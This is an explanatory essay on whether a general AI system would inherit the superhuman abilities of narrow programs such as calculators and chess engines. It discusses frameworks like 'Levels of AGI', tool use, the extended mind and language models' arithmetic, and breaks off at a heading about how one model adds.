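# Superhuman narrow AI and whether a general system would inherit its abilities

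## What do narrow, general and superhuman mean?

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess, matching photographs of faces or predicting the shape of a protein. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks. Machines have beaten people at single tasks for a long time, first at arithmetic and exact storage, later at board games and face matching. Many people infer that a general system will have all of those abilities and be superhuman at each of them from the start. That inference is hard to judge until its terms are defined more precisely, because "general" and "superhuman" are both comparative words and a system can have an ability in more than one way.

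Generality is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from G.0, for a system that cannot perform a task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can do every cognitive task a human can. They give G.1 to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which mastered one game and cannot transfer its skill even to a closely related one. Waymo's self-driving car gets G.2 because it performs several related driving tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot, gets G.3 because it works in different domains, such as translating, retrieving information and giving advice. A G.4 system can perform tasks in most human cognitive domains.

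The scale's main weakness is that there is no agreed way to count domains. A critic could split driving into perception, route planning and predicting other drivers, and move Waymo up a grade. Still, the scale usefully encourages people to say how broad a system is. ChatGPT-3.5 is general compared with AlphaGo but narrow compared with an office worker, who can spend a year learning a new job and keep what they learn.

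### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

A claim that a machine is superhuman is incomplete unless it specifies a measure, such as accuracy or speed, and a human baseline. The baseline states which people the machine is compared with and what aids they may use. The pocket calculator is a good example.

To multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper by the school method, a person works out 100 products of single digits and then does about as many additions. If each of these roughly 200 steps takes two seconds, the job takes nearly seven minutes. If the person makes one slip per thousand steps, the probability that the answer is right is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. At one slip per two hundred steps, this falls to 37%. (These rates are round assumptions for illustration.) A current processor chip does the same multiplication in about a billionth of a second and, for practical purposes,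 never gets it wrong.

The size of the chip's advantage depends on the human baseline. Most adults could not do this multiplication in their heads at all, so the chip is both faster and more accurate than an unaided average person. A champion of mental calculation might match its accuracy but would still be slower. An ordinary person with a calculator would be slower only by the ten seconds or so it takes to key in twenty digits.

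Changing the measure can even reverse the result. The product of two ten-digit numbers has nineteen or twenty digits. A scientific calculator with a ten-digit display shows only the first ten and a power of ten, while a person who multiplies on paper without mistakes gets every digit. If the score is the number of correct digits, the person scores higher than the calculator.

The calculator loses here because it has finite precision. It stores each number in a fixed amount of memory and rounds any number that does not fit. Plough's *Computers Can’t Do Math* (2024), a magazine essay, gives an example from a common computer format, the 32-bit float. This format can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, but just above that it can hold only every second one, so it cannot hold 16,777,217. A machine that uses only this format to calculate 16,777,217 − 16,777,216 normally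 rounds the larger number down to 16,777,216 when storing it, and so returns 0 instead of 1.

Engineers can raise this limit but not remove it. A 64-bit float can hold every whole number up to about nine quadrillion, and software can combine memory cells to store exact numbers thousands of digits long, until the memory runs out. The essay's other example, typing 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 into Google, is therefore weaker than it looks. Both numbers fit in a 64-bit float without rounding, so a wrong answer would come from the way one product handles numbers. The essay also argues, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that computers only simulate calculation. Even if that is right, it is a claim about what happens inside the machine and does not affect a comparison of speed and error rates.

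For abilities less clear-cut than multiplication, researchers differ over which people to compare a system with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", use adults who already have the skill, so a test of written English would include only people fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that writes passable Finnish would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample of the world's adults, but perhaps hardly anyone in a sample of fluent Finnish speakers.

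Some tests are also too easy to show that anything is superhuman. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, score a system on each task by its distance from the human average:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the system's score, $\mu$ is the average human score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people's scores vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, has a reported $z$ of 1.99 on AIME 2025, a contest for strong mathematics students, and −1.02 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.29 and 0.47. People average 64.2% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so a perfect score gives a $z$ of only 1.57, roughly the top 6% on a normal curve. Even a system with perfect accuracy would only tie with the people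 who solve every puzzle.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known attempt to combine these ideas is the grid in "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, which has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The paper defines narrow as covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
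|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
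| 4: Exceptional | at least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The cell for superhuman narrow AI contains AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence; AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games; and the chess engine Stockfish. The standard is high enough that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is one row lower. Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate because there is no standard set of tests for deciding them.

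"Levels of AGI" puts the calculator at the bottom of its grid, although its results at arithmetic would place it in the top row. This is because Level 0 is defined by the absence of AI and every other level by performance. That fits poorly with the paper's first principle, that a definition should look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Leaving the calculator out of the top row is also awkward for the question of which abilities a general system would have, because arithmetic and exact storage are the oldest superhuman abilities that machines have.

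In the general column, each level sets a minimum. A Competent AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The grid allows such a system to calculate or play chess better than anyone alive, but does not require it to. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass.

The grid has changed little since. A footnote in the current version renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but the rows, thresholds and columns are unchanged. Other researchers have objected mainly to the two columns. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer their graded scale as an improvement on a yes-or-no property. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, still presents the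 original levels and reports that criticism alongside them.

DeepMind's later work adds detail to the grid. Morris, Altman and colleagues treat a level as a floor of general ability with spikes above it, and they call a system "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses fall in different places from a typical person's. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring each system separately on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, to produce an ability profile instead of a single level of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also use ten cognitive domains but combine them into one figure, which gives 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, both older than the models of 2026. Two systems with the same total can have very different abilities, so an argument about inherited abilities needs the profile.

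The word "superhuman" can also describe a whole system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human interest, which rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo. It also calls current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. These descriptions are consistent if "superhuman" applies to one ability at a time.

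### Language models

Most of today's general systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function, that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

The weights are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, that hold whatever the model has learned. Training adjusts them bit by bit to improve the model's predictions. They usually stay fixed once people start using the model. Burnell and colleagues point out that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given.

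That text is the context window, which is everything the model can process at one time, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. A sentence outside the window affects the next prediction only if it was in the training data and left some trace in the model's weights.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. The steps stay in the context window, so the model can use them in later predictions, much as a person uses scrap paper.

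A tool call is a model's request to run an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine. The model writes the request as text in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and puts the result in the context window, where the model can read it.

### Four ways of having an ability

A system built on a language model can do arithmetic through its hardware, its weights, a built-in module or an outside tool. The same system can be perfect at arithmetic in one of these ways and poor at it in another.

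The chips that run a large language model carry out trillions of multiplications a second, since producing a prediction consists largely of multiplying by the model's weights. That speed doesn't by itself enable the model to answer 47 × 86, because the chip does the same kind of multiplication whatever the text is about, and the network receives the user's two numbers as pieces of text.

If the ability to multiply is in the weights, the network has learned in training to produce the right digits, either directly or through a chain of thought. Nobody wrote a multiplication procedure into it, and nothing guarantees that every digit will be correct.

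A built-in module is an exact program that engineers connect to the network's internal signals. For example, the network can pass two numbers to an adding circuit and get the exact sum back as another signal, without writing out a request. An outside tool, such as a calculator, does similar work, but the model has to recognise that it needs the tool, copy the digits correctly into a tool call and use the result properly. The calculation is as exact as the calculator, and any remaining mistakes are likely to be in the copying.

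Whether all four count as the system's own ability is partly a matter of choice, and researchers at one company made different choices within a few months. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues compared the bare model with unaided people, which they called a simplification. In March, Burnell and colleagues, including three of the same authors, preferred to test the whole system with its built-in tools and modules, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts of a commercial system. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the score reflects its searching rather than its memory. Their minimum condition is that the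 people in the comparison get the same tools as the machine, so that if the machine has a calculator, they do too, which removes most of its advantage at multiplication.

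## Why expect a general system to have every narrow ability, and why doubt it?

Two arguments lead people to expect that a general system will be superhuman at everything narrow systems already do well. The composition argument is that engineers can connect a general system to existing superhuman programs, so it will have their abilities. The lagging-ability argument is that machines overtake people at different tasks in different decades, so a machine that has only just caught up at the last task will already be far ahead at the rest. People often conflate the two arguments, but they depend on different premises, so one can fail even if the other holds.

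### Joining a general system to narrow programs

For a single ability, such as multiplication or chess, the composition argument has four premises:

1. A program exists that is superhuman at the ability.
2. Engineers, or the general system itself, can join the system to that program.
3. The joined system uses the program when a task calls for it, and the hand-over costs too little speed or accuracy to cancel the program's advantage.
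4. The program counts as part of the general system.

If all four premises are true, the general system is superhuman at that ability. Repeating the argument for every existing narrow program leads to the conclusion that the general system has all of their abilities. Nobody disputes that superhuman programs exist for arithmetic and chess, so the disagreement is about the other three premises.

The premise about the hand-over is easy to overlook. Suppose a general system has a perfect calculator. To take some invented rates, it uses the calculator for 95% of multiplication problems, copies the numbers correctly 99% of the time and reports the result correctly 99% of the time. If a failure at any step gives a wrong answer, the system is right 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 93%, of the time. That is better than the 82% for the careful person who multiplies ten-digit numbers on paper, but well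 below the calculator's 100%.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists several advantages that ordinary computer programs have over people. They repeat a task without boredom, follow long procedures without the slips people make when they are distracted or their short-term memory is full, and run simple steps in sequence far faster than neurons can. Programmers can also configure them completely. But Yudkowsky warns that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". He argues that what makes something a mind lies many layers above the code, so predicting a real AI's skills from a computer's would be like predicting a person's from an amoeba's.

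His other list, of advantages that minds in general could have over human ones, does include a kind of composition. A sufficiently intelligent AI might write new programs into its own thinking, as if Garry Kasparov, the chess champion whom Deep Blue beat, could connect his brain to a computer and write search routines that fed his intuitive perception of the board. This is much closer to a built-in module than to a tool call, because the search would change how the position looked to Kasparov rather than give him advice. An advanced system might achieve this, but not every general system would start with it.

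Yudkowsky expected some superhuman skills to come before human-level general intelligence. If programmers gave an AI something like a sense for code, comparable to the human visual system, it might beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still below theirs. He did not think a collection of specialised programs would add up to general intelligence, and he suspected that such programs could not even match people in most single contexts. AlphaGo and AlphaFold have since made that suspicion look too pessimistic, which helps the composition argument because there are more programs to combine.

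The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of the book, summarises the list. The hardware advantages are the speed and number of computing elements, internal communication speed, storage capacity, reliability, lifespan and sensors. The software advantages include easy editing and copying, shared memories and goals, and new modules, senses and algorithms.

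Bostrom notes that current transistors switch over a million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI calculates that a scientist who thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of work in an hour. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in his review that running faster only saves time, but for multiplication, saving time is most of the benefit. The argument is weaker when it moves from transistor speed to thinking speed, because a system may need billions of transistor operations for a single thought. MIRI allows for this, and accepts that an AGI unlike a human could be slower than people at particular tasks.

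Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives another reason why faster hardware may add less than it seems to. Computers have gained power mainly by running more processors side by side, and some work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law gives the speedup $S$ from using $n$ processors instead of one, when a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel:

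$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/n}$$

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, a million processors make it only about 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. Extra processors can still help with larger problems, and Sotala suggests that they might give a digital mind something like a larger working memory.

Sotala puts more weight on modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. A specialised method can exploit regularities in its problem that a general method has to ignore. He therefore thinks that a mind able to design new modules for itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. One benchmark for production planning ran about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware accounting for a factor of about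 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000. An AGI that came across a paper with an improved algorithm could replace its old one with it.

This is a strong case that a digital mind could acquire narrow abilities, but it requires the mind to have access to its own code and to understand its own design well enough to know which changes make sense. Engineers could build an AGI to be easy to understand and modify, as Sotala points out, but they could also build one that is not. A language model's abilities are spread over billions of weights that no programmer wrote, and replacing its multiplication method with a better one is much harder when nobody can locate the existing method.

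A short LessWrong post, *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, questions whether general intelligence brings narrow skills with it. It cites mild autism, which can impair people's social skills despite their general intelligence, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* using large amounts of data and clever algorithms, without general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI with above-human social intelligence might still be unable to control a robot body or recognise images well. According to the post, a superintelligence would probably acquire such skills eventually, but this could take a long time.

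It then asks whether building good narrow AIs makes it much easier for a general one to gain their skills, by co-opting the programs or copying them. A system can co-opt a chess engine by sending it positions and playing the moves it returns, without understanding how the engine works. Copying the skill could mean installing the engine's code as a built-in module, or training the system's own weights until it plays as well unaided. Once the engine exists, co-opting it takes almost no work. Having the engine helps much less with training the weights, although it can supply an unlimited number of good games to learn from.

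### Waiting for the last ability

The lagging-ability argument draws on an image that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1998, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020). Moravec described human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Improving computers are like water slowly flooding it. The water covered the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec thought that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

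If the water ever reaches the highest peak, it will be very deep over the lowlands. That is the lagging-ability argument, and it can be written as four premises:

1. Machines overtake people at different abilities at different times.
2. Once machines are ahead at an ability, they stay ahead.
3. A system counts as general only when its weakest important ability reaches the human level.
4. One system holds all of these abilities, and it does not lose the old ones when it gains new ones.

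Suppose a system has three abilities, each scored as a multiple of human performance. It scores 1,000,000 at arithmetic, 100 at recall and 0.25 at planning. Its planning score doubles every year, while the other two stay the same. After $t$ years its planning score is $0.25 \times 2^t$, which reaches 1 when $t = 2$. An announcement at that point that the system had reached human level would be true only of its planning, since its arithmetic and recall would already be far above human level. A year later its planning score would be 2, and the system would outperform humans at all three.

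The example also shows why the date has to depend on the weakest ability. The geometric mean of the starting scores is the cube root of 1,000,000 × 100 × 0.25, or about 292. By that average, the machine was already hundreds of times better than a person, even though it planned only a quarter as well. Under a rule that requires only most abilities, like the one in "Levels of AGI", the system would count as general from the start because it passes on two of the three, even though it was still poor at planning.

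The premise that one system holds everything is the one that usually goes unstated. Moravec's water is "computer performance", which means the best result by any computer anywhere. Suppose that the three scores in the example belong to three machines:

| Machine, after two years | Arithmetic | Recall | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Database | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Planning system | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
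| Best of the three on each ability | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |

The bottom row is unchanged and describes a hypothetical machine. The planning system has the best claim to be general, because it is at least half as good as a person at everything and matches people at planning. But it is worse than a person at arithmetic.

Engineers could build the machine in the bottom row in two ways. They can join the planning system to the calculator and the database, but then the conclusion depends on every premise of the composition argument. Or they can train one system to do all three jobs. The new system would then have to achieve the million-fold lead at arithmetic itself, and the lead that calculators have held since the 1940s is no evidence that it will. A neural network can also forget an old skill when training on a new task changes the weights that the skill depended on. So the lagging-ability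 argument gives independent support only where a single system already has the early abilities and keeps them.

AI also overtakes people at a skill less cleanly than the waterline image suggests. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discusses data that the researcher Katja Grace collected on chess programs, which took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. The essay suggests that one reason is that each skill is a mixture of smaller skills. At the time of the essay, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped worse with ice or an animal in the road, so their overall ability fell somewhere within the range of human drivers. Even after Deep Blue's victory, people could find and exploit weaknesses in chess programs. If some of the smaller skills within each ability lag behind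 the rest, a system could score 1 for planning and still plan many things worse than any adult would.

The essay describes it as odd that such mixtures so often average out within the human range. A reader replied below it that this happens because people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets. This also matters for Moravec's landscape, because the people who drew it chose tasks that people do.

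None of the writers who list machine advantages expects an AI to have all of them. Yudkowsky describes a mind as having an "ability surface" with hills and spikes, and sees no grounds for expecting an AI to have a human balance of skills. He thinks some abilities matter more than others, since an AI that is very good at learning or improving itself tends to get better at other things too. MIRI expects an AGI to specialise in some domains and neglect others, and cites Bostrom's view that an AI improving itself would sooner acquire electrical engineering than impressionist painting, because engineering helps with many more goals. On this account, a general system would gain the narrow abilities that are useful to it or its builders, probably including arithmetic, but not necessarily every narrow ability.

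### Can a mind use the hardware it runs on?

The best-known objection to a fast-adding AI comes from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). At the end of a chapter on the prospects of AI, Hofstadter guesses that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. A person's neurons carry out enormous amounts of calculation, but the person cannot use them directly to total a grocery bill. People think in concepts, and their concept of two is tied to pairs, dominoes, evenness and the shape of the numeral. Hofstadter expects an intelligent program to have the same associations, and to add slowly because of them.

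The Slate Star Codex essay illustrates the loss of speed with a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. The computer's chip performs billions of operations a second, but her calculator performs only a couple. The essay suggests that human arithmetic may work like this, with a brain built for other purposes laboriously imitating a calculator. Memory is a similar case. By one estimate the brain could store 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million billion bytes), yet the essay's author cannot always remember his sixteen-digit credit card number, which would fit in seven bytes.

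A related objection is that any learner that builds a new skill from old ones may end up with a roundabout method. Basic arithmetic is simple enough that a hobbyist can wire up a circuit for it in a weekend, yet children take years to learn it and remain slow and prone to mistakes. They seem to build it from abilities they already have: they learn to count as a sequence of words, recognise small quantities by sight, and memorise multiplication tables as verbal facts. A system that learned language first might likewise do sums by way of language. Calculating prodigies have neurons like everyone else's, which suggests that the method matters as much as the hardware.

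These objections confirm that a fast chip does not by itself make a system good at multiplication, and they give some reason to doubt that a learned skill will be as fast and exact as a programmed one. Experiments can measure how far today's language models share the human difficulty.

These arguments are much weaker against built-in modules, because a neural network differs from a brain in how easily it can be accessed. People cannot add directly with their neurons, partly because they cannot write numbers into particular cells and read out the answers. Engineers can read and write any signal inside a neural network that runs on a computer they control. They may not know what the signal means, which is a serious engineering problem, but they can work on it in a way that no surgeon can with a brain.

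Hofstadter's guess about adding calls for caution because another prediction in the same list was wrong. He predicted that no program devoted only to chess would beat every human player, and that a program able to do so would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. However, that prediction was about how far a narrow program could go, so its failure does not refute his guess about what a general program would inherit.

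### Give it a calculator

The obvious reply is to attach a calculator. A general system needn't learn arithmetic as a child does, because a few lines of code can supply exact answers. Hofstadter considered this and thought that such a machine would combine a reliable part that had no intelligence with an intelligent part that made mistakes, and would be no more trustworthy than a person with a pocket calculator. The invented 93% above illustrates his point, since all the errors came from the intelligent part. But that part could improve. If the system recognised the need for the calculator 99.9% of the time, and was as reliable at copying in the problem and reporting the answer, it would be right in about 99.7% of cases. Philosophy can't decide whether real systems are closer to 93% or 99.7%.

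Another reply is that competition would fill the gaps. Suppose a company releases a general system that is bad at arithmetic. Unless it keeps its methods secret, someone else can build the same system without the flaw, and customers will prefer it. This is a good reason to expect that useful, easily added abilities will not stay missing for long, but a poor reason to expect every ability from the start. Somebody has to build the flawed system first, and competition only pushes companies to fix flaws that customers notice and care about. A firm that sells an assistant for tax returns has a strong reason to fix its arithmetic but hardly any to make it play chess like a grandmaster. Some abilities also take much longer to add than others. Adding a calculator takes an afternoon, whereas adding the skilled use of a robot hand may take years, even if a separate machine already has that skill.

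Sceptics have a good answer to both replies, because people have calculators too. If a tool makes the machine superhuman at multiplication, it does the same for a person, so the machine has no natural advantage.

The machine's remaining advantage is mainly the speed of the connection. Suppose a job requires 10,000 multiplications of ten-digit numbers, and each result requires a small decision about what to multiply next. A person who needs ten seconds to key in each pair of numbers would spend 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, on typing alone. A general system that makes one tool call a second would finish the calls in under three hours, and a system with a built-in module might do the calculations in a fraction of a second. But if the decisions follow a fixed rule, the person can write a short program to do the whole job, and the gap nearly disappears. So the advantage is large only when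 calculation and judgement must alternate many times.

This claim is weaker than the original, but it may be the one that matters in practice. Designing a bridge or searching a company's accounts for fraud involves this kind of alternation between decisions and calculations. But calling a machine superhuman at such work is a claim about the whole job, in which the decisions matter as much as the calculations.

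### When is a tool part of the system?

Whether an attached program counts as part of the system is a version of an older question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Inga, who remembers the address of a museum she wants to visit, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. Their principle is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside.

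They do not extend this to everything a person could consult. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, uses it routinely, can easily get at its contents, and trusts what he reads without checking. They also mention that he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

Under these conditions, a calculator that a general system can always reach, regularly uses and automatically trusts is much like Otto's notebook. A chess engine that the system could find on the web and install, if its operator allowed it, is more like a book in a library that Otto has never visited. A search engine falls somewhere in between, because it is easy to reach but a sensible user does not trust everything it returns.

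The same test applies to people, most of whom carry a phone with a calculator. If a permanent calculator is part of the machine, the phone is arguably part of its owner, and the person and the machine are again about equal at multiplication. The idea of the extended mind therefore gives no special support to the claim that machines inherit abilities. It does require treating people and machines alike, much as Burnell and colleagues' rule about tools does.

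One can also reject the idea that a reliable connection makes a tool part of its user. A kettle has a constant, reliable connection to the power station it depends on, but nobody thinks the power station is part of the kettle. Similarly, one might say that Otto simply has a poor memory and a good notebook. No experiment could settle this, because both sides agree about everything Otto does. For most practical purposes, the useful course is to state where the boundary lies, counting a system's tools when asking what it can accomplish and leaving them out when asking what it could still do after losing its connection to them.

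### Human-level AI and AGI

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of machine. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, imagines testing a company's new AI by asking it to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise a phone number. It fails at both. The company explains that the AI is human-level, and that most people can't do those things either. The company's description would be accurate, and such a machine might even need deliberate limits to match people so closely, just as Alan Turing expected that a machine passing as a person would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

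Yampolskiy uses "AGI" to mean something far broader. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and a true AGI would be a superset of all possible narrow AIs. Humans don't meet this definition, which he illustrates with an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun: if a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its million or so fibres in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other children, although the brain would still receive the same information. He also lists things that narrow systems could do by 2020 and that people cannot, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke.

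By this definition, a general system has every narrow ability. Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that the debate about how quickly one would follow the other is settled "from definitions". *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) repeats the conclusion almost word for word.

A definition does not determine what anyone will build, though. If AGI has to be a superset of every possible narrow AI, then a system that could do every office job in the world but could not identify smokers from their eyes would not be an AGI, yet its arrival would matter just as much as if it were. Being able to learn an ability is also different from having it. A system that could learn chess to any standard would still lose to a child if it had never encountered the game. Yampolskiy's definition concerns what an agent can learn, while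 the common argument about inheritance concerns what it can do from the start.

His more practical claim is that software abilities can be combined, at least in theory, whereas nobody can easily transfer one person's skills to another to create a person with all human skills. If engineers put all the abilities of the machines of 2020 into one agent, he argues, it would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This version of the composition argument depends heavily on averaging over all possible problems, most of which no person would ever want solved.

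### Superhuman and subhuman side by side

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that "human level" is a point AI will pass as it improves. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which are far above people in some areas and far below them in others. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern and "strange" if they do not. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, and think that even within one domain it may follow a brilliant insight with a mistake few people would make.

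Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are endless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 10 for arithmetic, 9 for recall and 3 for planning, and an office worker scores 3, 4 and 8. With equal weights, the machine leads 22 to 15. If planning counts three times as much, the worker leads 31 to 28. They argue that for any choice of weights, others are about equally reasonable, so there may be no fact about which of the two is more intelligent overall.

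If they are right, a new general system would not fit either of the usual expectations, that it will be roughly human at everything or that it will be superhuman at everything. They also conclude that a foolish mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad abilities.

Their forecast that even the most capable systems will keep failing at seemingly obvious tasks goes further than their argument that abilities do not fit on a single scale. Moravec's rising water gives a reason to doubt the forecast, since abilities that are subhuman today could later become superhuman. In the ARC-AGI-1 scores that Morris, Altman and colleagues published, for example, Google's Gemini models went from below the human average to above it in a single generation. A system could have a strange profile of abilities with none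 below the human level. The profile would then be useful for predicting what the system does best, but much less useful for finding tasks that people should keep for themselves.

Researchers can test only some of the premises in this debate. People have to choose where a system's boundary lies and whether "general" requires every ability or only most of them. But experiments can show whether a general system uses a narrow program when it should and how many errors the hand-over adds. For example, researchers can give the same model the same problems with and without a calculator and compare the scores. They can also compare a general model's unaided chess or face matching with that of a specialised program, and check whether training the model on new tasks has damaged its earlier skills.

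## How well do language models calculate without a calculator?

Arithmetic is the simplest test of whether a general system inherits the abilities of its hardware. A language model with two billion weights performs roughly two billion multiplications to write each piece of an answer, and the chip almost never gets one wrong. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested a model of about that size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, on 16,991 multiplication problems, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The model had to answer directly, without a calculator or written working, and got 56.4% of the problems right.

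A language model cannot directly apply the exact arithmetic of the chip it runs on to a user's problem, so without tools it has to use whatever method of calculation it learned in training.

### How numbers get in and out

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits from a fixed list. The network first converts each token into its own set of numbers, and nothing guarantees that the set for "10" lies between those for "9" and "11". Many developers build the list by merging characters that often occur together, which suits words better than numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in which 12345 is common enough to be one token, while 12346 is split into 123 and 46. A model can hardly learn what each digit's position is worth if numbers are split inconsistently.

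Tokenizers for newer models split numbers more regularly. Qwen models receive one digit per token. GPT-5 receives groups of three digits, counted from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People place commas by counting from the right, so that the groups line up with the thousands and millions. Groups counted from the left often don't, so the token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but for 12,300,000 in 12345678.

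The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects the mistakes it makes. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into three-digit tokens. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the two numbers, it was most often off by three places, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use one token per digit, was usually off by one. However, the models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall.

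Addition is also hard because a model normally writes the leftmost digit first, while people add from right to left, the direction in which carries move. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,444 + 55,556 is 100,000. The model has to work out every carry before it can write even the first digit correctly.

A language model's network consists of layers, each of which works on the signals from the layer before. Many calculations happen side by side within a layer, but the layers run one after another. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers, so one pass through the network allows at most 36 layers of work in sequence, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or the product of two twenty-digit numbers.

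A chain of thought removes this limit. When the model writes an intermediate result, that result re-enters the network at the first layer, and the next token is computed through another 36 layers. A hundred tokens of working therefore allow up to 3,600 layers of computation in sequence.

But a model can make a mistake at any written step. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B used the school method to multiply 62 by 79. It correctly wrote 558 for 9 × 62 and 4,340 for 70 × 62, then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, it got the same sum right.

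### How one model adds 36 and 59

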